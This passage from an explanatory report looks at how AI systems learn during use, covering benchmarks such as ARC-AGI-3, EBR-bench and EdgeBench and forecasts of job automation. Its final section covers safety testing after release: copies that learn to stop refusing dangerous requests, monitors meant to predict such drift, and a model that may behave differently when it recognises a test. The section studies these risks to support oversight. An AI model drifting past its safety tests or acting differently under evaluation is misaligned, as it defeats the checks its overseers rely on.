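The best unit depends on what is scarce. If a busy supervisor writes the corrections, the number of questions matters most. If the company needs the work by Friday, hours matter most. If a bad query could damage live orders, the tester should count queries. Every count also needs a starting point. The agent's 900,000 words exclude the text that trained the model, just as the analyst's 15,000 words exclude the analyst's schooling. Most of the agent's words are its own notes and query results, which it rereads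 at each step.

### Similar error curves in TutorGym

Weitekamp and colleagues put GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 in the place of students in 30 domains of a computer tutor that checks work step by step, and compared them with records from 192 people. Each model worked through 3 to 10 problems per domain, five times over. Whenever the tutor marked a step right or wrong, the software added that step and its mark to the prompt as an example. Averaged over all skills and domains, the models' error rates on first attempts fell over successive practice opportunities much as the people's did.

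As early as 2009, robotics researchers related the parameters of robots' learning curves to those of human students and studied how the quality of instruction affected them.

Weitekamp and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. They also continued each domain for as long as more than four of the 192 people had, so the end of a human curve may come from only five people, who may not be typical.

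Another of their results supports their suspicion that the examples mainly taught the models where and in what order to enter answers. In a separate test on the same tutors, without examples from earlier problems, GPT-4o produced a correct next step 71% of the time and Haiku 50%, so the models could do much of the mathematics before their first lesson.

### What a matching curve shows

Two learners can produce the same learning curve while learning different things. Suppose a correct answer requires both getting the mathematics right and entering each number in the right place in the tutor's interface. The students can all use the interface, and their chance of getting the mathematics right rises from 60% to 90% over ten problems. A model gets the mathematics right 95% of the time from the start, but its chance of using the interface correctly rises from 63% to 95%. Its success rate therefore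 also rises from about 60% (0.95 × 0.63) to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

A transfer test would distinguish the model from the students. The model would fall back to about 60% if the same mathematics appeared in an unfamiliar interface, while the students would stay near 90%. If the mathematics were new and the interface unchanged, the students would probably fall back and the model might not.

A match between an AI system's learning curve and a student's rules out some mechanisms. According to Weitekamp and colleagues, agents that learn by reinforcement from scratch need tens of thousands of examples in tutoring systems, so their curves look nothing like a student's. The language models could use feedback from a handful of problems. But averaging over many skills smooths almost any learner's curve, so its shape is weak evidence of how the learning happens.

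Better evidence would come from comparing details that are lost in the average, such as which skills are hardest, which wrong answers are common, and whether an order of lessons that helps people also helps the model. These details matter when testing lessons on simulated students before using them in a classroom. If the model struggles mainly with the answer boxes, the designer would improve the boxes, even though real students may need more help with fractions.

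GPT-4o and Haiku 3.5 date from 2024. Two benchmarks compare much newer models with people on games that are probably unfamiliar to both.

### Repeated play of an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the benchmark has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. The agents had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their 10 or 30 playthroughs would count.

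In July 2026, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert human player achieves. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

Epoch AI also measured a basic tactical skill against random play and the expert. Taking "fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The two measures below describe the same play.

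| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |

The models were about half of the way from random play to the expert in fatigue per round, but only a quarter of the way in rounds per day. Rounds per day is closer to what a player cares about, because more rounds leave more time for objectives.

The agents also explored few strategies. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but each model used one type for at least half of its learning playthroughs, and at least one never changed type. Limited exploration was only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step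 instructions helped more.

These results went out of date within months. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best. To measure improvement separately, Epoch AI calculates a learning score, which is similar to the gain:

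learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of two in a run of only two

In the short run, the agent knows that both playthroughs count. Taking the better of two playthroughs in each case makes luck affect both sides about equally. At the time of an outside audit in July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3.

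The software around the model also had a large effect. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the software summarized the model's history at 250,000 tokens instead of when the context window was almost full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games with no instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

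The reasoning behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark goes back to François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how well it performs a particular task. A program can become very good at one game through memorization or enormous amounts of practice, so a test of efficiency needs to use unfamiliar tasks and measure the resources the learner uses on them.

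The launch paper considers data, time, computing power and risk, and uses the number of actions as a single stand-in for all four. Counting actions penalizes blind trial and error, and a move in the game is the same for a person and a program. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions unless they change the game.

For each level, let h be the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game, and a the number the AI system took. Then

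level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose people needed 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions for the levels of a five-level game. An AI system takes 10, 40, 30 and 80, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is

(1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 5.5/15 ≈ 37%

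Without the squaring, it would have scored 47%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also limits the score for unfinished games. A system that completes four of five levels can't score above 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it takes.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how much scores have changed since then and how much they depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

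| Model | Standard harness (%) | Highest listed score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the others except Fable's 97.7%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists that score without naming the harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other high scores come from a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

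OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually its oldest moves. Sol scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history was summarized. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed scores from the two harnesses. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

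The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, because human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move. But it makes AI systems harder to compare with one another, since each provider has its own settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that are open to all users, provided that "the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

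### Fewer actions at a higher price

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By the benchmark's measure, which counts actions, it learned these games more efficiently than people did.

The result reverses when costs are compared. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of human testers at $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game solved. Because some attempts fail, the fair figure is the cost per solution. On the 25 public games, people solved 145 games in 342 attempts (42%), so each solution cost about 12.78/0.42 + 5 ≈ $35, about a ninth of Astra's cost per game. Astra played a harder set of games, on which human solutions would probably cost somewhat more.

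ARC Prize also gives a much lower human figure of 0.067 cents per game, which covers only the brain's energy use, priced as electricity. Comparing that with Astra's commercial computing price would be misleading, because Astra's price has to cover much more than electricity.

The price gap may not last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. During the games, it learned only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. But its developer had built it for this competition, whereas the human testers had never heard of ARC-AGI-3.

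A system can also use reasoning in place of actions. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. In another test, where it could run code, it wrote programs that simulated each game and searched for plans. Moves inside these simulations don't count as actions. ARC Prize acknowledges that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a low action count in that test reflects the tools as well as the AI system. The test also shows that a system can match or beat people's results by quite different means.

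### What a fair human baseline needs

A baseline should specify which people it represents. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game solved it. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objects that the number of actions to beat comes only from people who succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a system that scored 60% on those games would beat the average tester but fall well short of the official "human" level.

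The first ARC test had the same ambiguity. *H-ARC* (2024) found that people averaged 64.2% on the test's public evaluation set, but that 790 of the 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one person within three attempts.

An AI system's score can depend greatly on which person it is compared with. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline used to be the second-best player on each level, and that the median player replaced it partly because one lucky early choice could set the standard. If the second-best person needed 20 actions and the median person 30, a system that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Across the whole benchmark, this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a point at a time when most AI scores were near zero.

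Prior knowledge has to be comparable too. The human testers saw each ARC-AGI-3 game only once, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The launch paper suggests that something like this happened with the earlier ARC tests. While solving one of their puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC tests' own number code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In EBR-bench, the 15 human participants varied in their experience of *Earthborne Rangers*, so their average mixes beginners with people who already knew the game. Separate averages for the two groups would be more informative.

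People and AI systems also need the same instructions and the same task. Epoch AI gave people and agents nearly the same information, but until late August the agents' prompt was less clear that they had to discover the 21 objectives themselves. In September, Epoch AI banned a card that had let Astra bypass much of the game. The best human player had also used it. Astra's published score is from the game without the card, while the human reference lines are from the game with it, which may make Astra look slightly worse than it is.

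Incentives affect people more visibly than they affect programs. Epoch AI paid $30 an hour, plus 25% for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for reaching 15. ARC Prize paid a fixed fee and $5 per solved game, and a few people responded by abandoning hard games to look for easy ones. The researchers excluded those sessions. People also earned the $5 however many moves they took, so they had little financial reason to use fewer, even though the benchmark counts moves.

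Limits on time or actions should leave both people and AI systems room to learn. EBR-bench participants had up to 60 hours, enough for ten playthroughs at a normal speed. In ARC-AGI-3, people had to stop after 30 minutes per game, while models were cut off in official runs after five times the human number of actions on a level. These limits could stop a person who was slow but used few actions, or a model that was fast but used many.

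Finally, learning has to be calculated the same way for people and agents. Epoch AI subtracts people's results in their first two playthroughs from their results in the last two, but compares agents with separate copies that had only two playthroughs. People knew that their first games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them and appeared to learn more than they did, though Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records. Epoch AI says people can't be tested the way the agents were, but a second group of people could play only two games, knowing that both count.

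The cost of a second group is an obstacle. Only 13 people completed the EBR-bench study. If their scores had a standard deviation of 5 objectives, the standard error of their average would be 5/√13 ≈ 1.4, so a model that beat that average by one objective might not outperform similar people on average.

For the garden-tool course, a tester could hire 40 analysts who had never seen the company's data. Half would take the whole course, and half would start at question 21. Two groups of agents would do the same, with identical hints. The tester would pay the analysts for each right first answer and record questions, hours and cost for everyone. The difference between the two human groups' average scores on the last 20 questions would measure what people gained from the first 20. If analysts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, that difference would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.20²/20)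 ≈ 0.06. A test with 40 people could detect a gain of 0.20, but it could not show whether people gained 0.05 more than the agent.

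## Using teachability in forecasts

The simplest forecast of AI at work assumes a system stays the same until its developer releases a better one. If the system also improves during use, the forecaster needs to know its score at release, how fast it learns, the highest score it can reach, and whether its copies share what they learn.

Suppose an insurer will hand over claims sorting once a system gets 80% of claims right. The current release starts at 50%, and each new release, every six months, starts 10 points higher. With no learning in use, the insurer has to wait 18 months. But suppose that a supervisor corrects 50 claims a month for each copy, and that each copy follows the exponential curve from earlier, with a ceiling of 90% and a rate of 0.005 per corrected claim:

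P(n) = 0.90 − 0.40·e^(−0.005n)

This reaches 0.80 after about 277 corrected claims, or 5.5 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|
| No learning in use | 18 months |
| One copy learns alone | 5.5 months |
| The same, but starting at 60% | 4.4 months |
| The same, but with twice the learning rate | 2.8 months |
| The same, but with a ceiling of 75% | Never, with this release |
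| 20 copies share everything they learn | 8 days |
| 20 copies share, but only a tenth of each lesson helps the others | 1.9 months |

A forecaster who tracked only scores at release would miss most of these differences. The eight-day figure is optimistic because it assumes that 1,000 corrections spread over 20 copies teach as much as 1,000 in a row. If all 20 copies lack the same rule on the first morning, 20 supervisors will make the same correction, and those 20 corrections will teach only one rule.

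The forecast also has to specify what happens when a new model replaces the old one. The new model can read the old model's notes, but changes to the old model's weights usually can't be transferred, so the new model may have to learn the job again.

### EdgeBench's trend in learning speed

The learning rate may rise from one generation of models to the next. To measure this, *EdgeBench* used the 18 tasks on which models made similarly poor first attempts. The researchers ran models released since September 2025 three times on each task and defined learning speed as the average gain in score over two hours. They then fitted a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to the learning speeds of the top two models at each release date.

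Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). EdgeBench summarizes the trend as a doubling about every three months.

The two figures don't quite agree. Eightfold growth over 221 days is three doublings, or one every 221/3 ≈ 74 days. Doubling every 91 days would multiply the gain by only 2^(221/91) ≈ 5.4 over the same period. Both figures can be correct, because the fitted line depends on all the points and the eightfold figure depends on only two. Suppose five models, released at equal intervals over the 221 days, gain 2, 8, 8, 8 and 16 points. The last gain is eight times the first, but the best-fitting line rises by only 2.4 doublings, or one every 92 days.

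The choice of doubling time affects the forecast. Doubling every 74 days would multiply learning speed by about 31 over the following year, while doubling every 91 days would multiply it by about 16.

### How far to trust the trend

Later models turned a larger fraction of their submissions into new best scores, which is some evidence that they used feedback better. Submitting more often might explain why the newer GPT models gained more, but it doesn't explain the gains in other families, whose newer models didn't submit more. The fraction of improving submissions isn't a measure of learning by itself, though. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 had the highest fraction of the five models but finished well behind Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

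A more serious problem is that a two-hour gain, like the gain over fresh restarts, includes points for finishing work already begun. The restarts can't show how much of the gain comes from learning, because each one lasted two hours, and the researchers tried them only with Opus 4.8. The trend therefore shows that newer agents get further in two hours from similar first attempts, but nobody has shown that the part due to experience grew eightfold.

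The models' gains after the first two hours also differed much less than their scores at two hours. On all 134 tasks, the two-hour scores ranged from 23.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 39.0 for Opus 4.8. Over the next ten hours, the five models gained between 7.7 and 12.3 points. GLM-5.1 was almost 11 points behind GPT-5.5 at two hours but gained about as much afterward (11.4 points against 11.6). Points may be harder to gain for a model that is already ahead, so this doesn't prove that the models learn equally well. But a trend in two-hour gains is a poor basis for predicting how much a system will improve over a month.

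EdgeBench gives a 95% confidence band around its fitted line, but a band fitted to models doesn't normally include the uncertainty from using a small set of tasks. A different 18 tasks might have given another slope. A growth ratio is also very sensitive to error when the starting value is small. If the earliest model gained 3 points and the latest gained 24, the growth is eightfold, but an error of one point in the first figure could make it as low as sixfold or as high as twelvefold.

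Agent software is another possible cause. GPT models ran in Codex and all the others in Claude Code, so a trend line through the leading models can reflect differences in software as well as in models. The eightfold comparison reduces this problem because it uses GPT models in Codex at both ends, but Codex may suit GPT-5.5 better than a model seven months older.

The trend covers only seven months and starts when, according to EdgeBench, leading systems first became capable of sustained autonomous runs. Early gains may have been low because agents broke down or lost track of the task. Fixing those failures could produce a burst of growth that doesn't continue.

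Growth in points also cannot continue for long. First attempts averaged about 7 out of 100, which leaves 93 points to gain. If the best model now gains 25 points in two hours, one doubling would raise the gain to 50, and a second would raise it to 100, which is more than the 93 available. The measured trend would then flatten within six months even if systems kept learning faster. Measuring the time needed to gain a fixed number of points avoids this limit. If one model needs 120 minutes to gain 20 points and a later one needs 15 minutes, learning speed has risen eightfold.

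### Why other learning tests show less improvement

Systems have improved much less on other tests. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it, and in July 2026 leading models barely improved over 30 playthroughs in EBR-bench. Differences between the tests could explain this.

| Test | What carries over | Feedback | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
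| EdgeBench | Unfinished work, notes and context from the same task | Repeated scores or comments on the same piece of work | The agent's first attempt |
| Continual Learning Bench | Mainly knowledge that helps with later questions | Usually some after each question | A wiped copy |
| EBR-bench | Experience of a game that starts again each time | The results of play | Copies with only two playthroughs |

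Differences in tasks and feedback are a likely explanation for the contrast between EdgeBench and EBR-bench. The age of the models can't explain it, because GPT-5.5, the last model in EdgeBench's eightfold comparison, was also one of the models that barely improved on EBR-bench. On EdgeBench, an agent can keep its best solution, change one part and find out whether the score rises. In the gravitational-wave task, the judge scored five components separately. The agent saw that the motion of the two black holes was the weakest component and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 with 17 submissions in one hour. A playthrough of EBR-bench's card game depends on hundreds of choices, and a poor result doesn't show which of them to change.

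Newer models seem to do better with vaguer feedback. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one EBR-bench setting. The two results are compatible if agents first became good at improving their work under a precise grader, and only later at learning from experience that is harder to interpret.

A tester could check this by running an old and a new model on the same EdgeBench tasks, once with detailed feedback and once with only a total score. If the new model's advantage nearly disappears with only the total score, the three-month doubling mostly reflects improvement at using a good grader.

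Until someone runs such a test, the trend is most relevant to jobs like speeding up a program, where the work accumulates and a computer can grade it in minutes. It provides little evidence about jobs where feedback is rare and each assignment is new.

### Whether learning on the job is the main barrier

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that most jobs are of the second kind. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated language models 5 out of 10 at such tasks. Patel thought the underlying problem was that the models didn't get better with practice as an employee does. A model could pick up Patel's style halfway through a session, then lose it when the session ended. Summaries helped only partly, because they sometimes left out the reason for a hard-won improvement and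 Claude Code would then undo it.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. If AI progress stopped, Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Such an AI would have an enormous effect, because its copies could combine what they had learned in every job.

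Two replies disagreed with the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave even odds that AI would learn this way by the end of 2028, because automated programmers would speed up the research needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that something other than the inability to learn on the job limited AI at most useful tasks. AI systems at the time couldn't match people on software projects that took three hours, mostly because they were bad at working independently or got confused.

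A stateless run can help show whether Patel or Greenblatt is right about a given job. If a wiped copy does worse than a new employee on the first morning, something besides learning is limiting its performance. If it matches the new employee but does worse than one with six months' experience, and its own practice doesn't close the gap, Patel is right about that job.

Others think that longer contexts and written notes will be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in mid-2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning (learning that persists during use) was easier than it seemed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6 searched older projects on the same computer, found that a dataset had caused trouble two months earlier, and allowed for the problem in its new plan. An engineer picks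 up much the same kind of knowledge over months of work, and the model did so without any change to its weights.

Ball's example is convincing for facts that someone has written down, as is common in software, but less so for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing which moment of an interview will hold an audience. The results on Continual Learning Bench also give reason for doubt, because models with access to the full history still missed most of the available improvement, though those models are now old.

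Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent has to keep updating what it knows. They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found little agreement on any of this. All the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint on only three of the 18 numerical questions. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most jobs would be a continual learner.

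The survey had fewer than a dozen respondents, too few to represent the field, but it shows that they disagreed partly about definitions. One respondent would have raised a 40% estimate to 65% if working prototypes counted. Another thought that AI companies might already be close, because their internal agents share code and files of written skills. A forecast of "continual learning by 2029" therefore means little without a stated test, such as a normalized gain of 50% over a month of work on an unfamiliar job.

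### Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel still expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task. Patel also found it very implausible that automated researchers would solve this problem while they lacked the basic learning abilities of children.

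Patel (2026) reversed that last judgment in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The essay predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Patel argues that AI research is similar, since developers mainly care whether a new method makes training measurably better.

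Patel (2026) still claims that poor learning holds AI back at work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't do a video editor's job. Patel now also claims that AI can become excellent at AI research without learning as people do, and that this research will then supply the missing abilities.

The disagreement is now mostly about that second step. Lambert agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run. But Lambert doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If Lambert is right, engineering could become much faster while models' ability to learn in use improves slowly.

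Patel suggests measuring general progress partly by how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, and says people are still much faster. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this, and GPT-6 Astra already needs fewer actions than people on nearly every level. Yet Patel doesn't think GPT-6 can replace an editor. Fast learning in small games with clear goals is evidently a weak predictor of whether a system can learn a job, so forecasters should want tests that last weeks and use the kind of feedback employees get.

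### What current forecasts leave out

The most detailed recent forecasts don't use a measured rate of learning as an input. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast coding automation using the length of programming tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that by November they thought an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The methods they summarize extrapolate from research judgment, the speed-up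 that staff report, and the share of research tasks that AI handles.

These may be the right inputs for a forecast of AI research. Automating all white-collar work is different, because much of that work depends on what people learn in a particular firm. A short gap between the two milestones makes sense only if automated researchers quickly find a way for AI systems to learn on the job, or if systems become so capable at release that they need little such learning.

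Other forecasters expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. To count as evidence about teachability, a report of that result would have to include how much practice each game took and whether the developer had trained the system on similar games.

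### Measurements that would change a forecast

The table lists results that should move a forecast of AI doing whole jobs.

| Measurement | Would bring the date forward | Would push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over wiped copies during a month on a real job | The gain keeps growing after the first week | The gain levels off within days, well below an experienced employee's level |
| Fitted ceiling, checked against later results | It is above the level the job requires | It is below that level, even with more corrections |
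| Score in a new session or after a change of model | Most of the gain survives | Each change sends the system back to its untaught level |
| One copy's lessons given to another copy at a different firm | The second copy needs far fewer corrections | The lessons don't help, or make it worse |
| Corrections needed per skill, compared with new employees | Similar numbers when feedback is sparse | Many times more than people need |
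| Gain from experience in successive models, with the same software and tasks | It rises steadily | Only scores at release rise |

A small gain from instruction is not an obstacle if the system can already do the job at release. If scores at release rise fast enough, AI could take over many jobs while its measured gains shrink. Forecasters should therefore compare both the gain and the score after a month of work with what the job requires.

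The size of the adjustment depends on how uncertain the forecaster was about each number. In the insurer's example, if a test showed that the learning rate is 0.01 instead of 0.005, the date would move forward by less than three months. If a test showed that the ceiling is 75% instead of 90%, the insurer would have to wait for at least one new release. A month-long trial that measures the ceiling well may therefore be more useful than a precise estimate of the early learning rate.

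## Limiting what a system can become after release

Before release, developers test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, and whether it refuses to help. If the model keeps learning after release, those results gradually stop applying to the version customers use. A teachability test can estimate how soon that happens.

### How a release test expires

The ordinary tasks in *EdgeBench* can illustrate this, although nothing in them is dangerous. Suppose a regulator banned any agent that scores above 45 on them. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours of work, so a two-hour test would place it below the limit. Its fitted curve reaches 45 when

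55 / (1 + (0.8/t)^0.93) = 45

which gives t ≈ 4 hours. The measured average was 45.7 at four hours and 51.3 at twelve. The two-hour result was accurate, but it was out of date two hours later.

The early part of the curve was already a warning. The fitted score is 30.3 after one hour and 38.6 after two. A straight line through those points on a logarithmic time scale reaches 46.8 after four. Such forecasts often err on the safe side, as the earlier one for Opus 4.8 at twelve hours did. But a line through GLM-5.1's scores at two and four hours predicts 37.4 at twelve, which is exactly what it scored, so a tester can't count on a safety margin.

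The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a more realistic example. CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, updates its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. At release it has only a limited ability to exploit software flaws. Over six months of working with security researchers, who discuss such flaws for good reasons, it gets better at exploiting them. Nobody attacks CodeBot or intends the change, but the original test result no longer applies.

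### Long courses before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve the problem by testing every copy of a general-purpose system after every lesson, because each user's copy learns something different. They propose finding out before release what a system could become through learning, and then forecasting how particular copies are likely to change.

Testers put many copies of a system through long controlled courses. Some lessons follow scripts, including hostile ones. Others come from simulated users who react to the system's answers, and in some courses the system chooses what to do next. Scripts alone would miss how a system's behaviour changes what it learns next. For example, an agent that answers chemistry questions well will probably get more of them. At intervals the testers suspend learning and measure both ability and conduct. They can then estimate how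 often ordinary use produces a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and how much effort a hostile user would need to produce one.

The records from these courses can be used to train a monitor. Each record links a copy's state and the lessons that followed to its later test results. After release, the monitor could estimate the chance that a customer's copy will pass a threshold in its next ten sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want it to report its uncertainty and raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict.

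The courses have to resemble real use, which may be difficult. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that after months of real work, an agent's memories refer to and depend on one another. Testers can generate an equally large set of false memories, but reproducing those connections is much harder. A system might also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test.

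### Forecasting when behaviour will switch

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing forecast of this kind, for in-context learning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism or psychopathy, and measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same character. The probability changed slowly at first, then rose quickly and levelled off.

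Their explanation treats each example as evidence about which character the model should play. If p is the chance of an answer in character after N examples, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

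| Examples seen | 0 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer in character | 2% | 12% | 24% | 50% | 84% |

A tester who stopped at 16 examples would see mostly normal answers. The formula also gives the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) = 8² = 64

If safety training lowered b from −4 to −5, this point would move from 64 examples to 100. In this model, a stronger starting tendency to behave well delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

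Bigelow and colleagues' forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fit. However, they had also strengthened or weakened each trait by altering the model's internal activations, and the left-out data came from alteration strengths not used in the fit. The result therefore doesn't show that the first 32 examples can predict behaviour after 128. They also used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, forecast average behaviour, and made every example push in the same direction, whereas a real customer's lessons are more mixed.

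### Sensitivity to small differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could defeat such forecasts. One is familiar from weather forecasting, where tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If two copies of a system differ by d₀ at the start, their difference after t sessions may grow as

d(t) = d₀·e^(λt)

where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the difference doubles every session, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 5 points. A starting error of 0.1 points reaches that size in about six sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would add only about three more.

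Nobody has shown that AI systems that learn in use behave this way, though Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible for every kind of learning. A tester can check directly by copying an agent, changing one word of one lesson for one of the copies, and then giving both the same course. If their scores drift far apart, long forecasts for individual copies won't work, though the average may still be predictable. *EdgeBench*'s averages were easy to forecast a few hours ahead, but its single runs stalled and jumped. Monitoring one customer's copy requires a forecast of a single run.

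### More than one stable outcome

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, depending on its early experience. Suppose an assistant notes that a customer dislikes warnings. It gives fewer warnings, the customer doesn't complain, and the assistant takes this as confirmation. Another copy that began with the opposite note could settle just as firmly into giving many warnings. Instruction courses that start similarly might reveal only one of these patterns.

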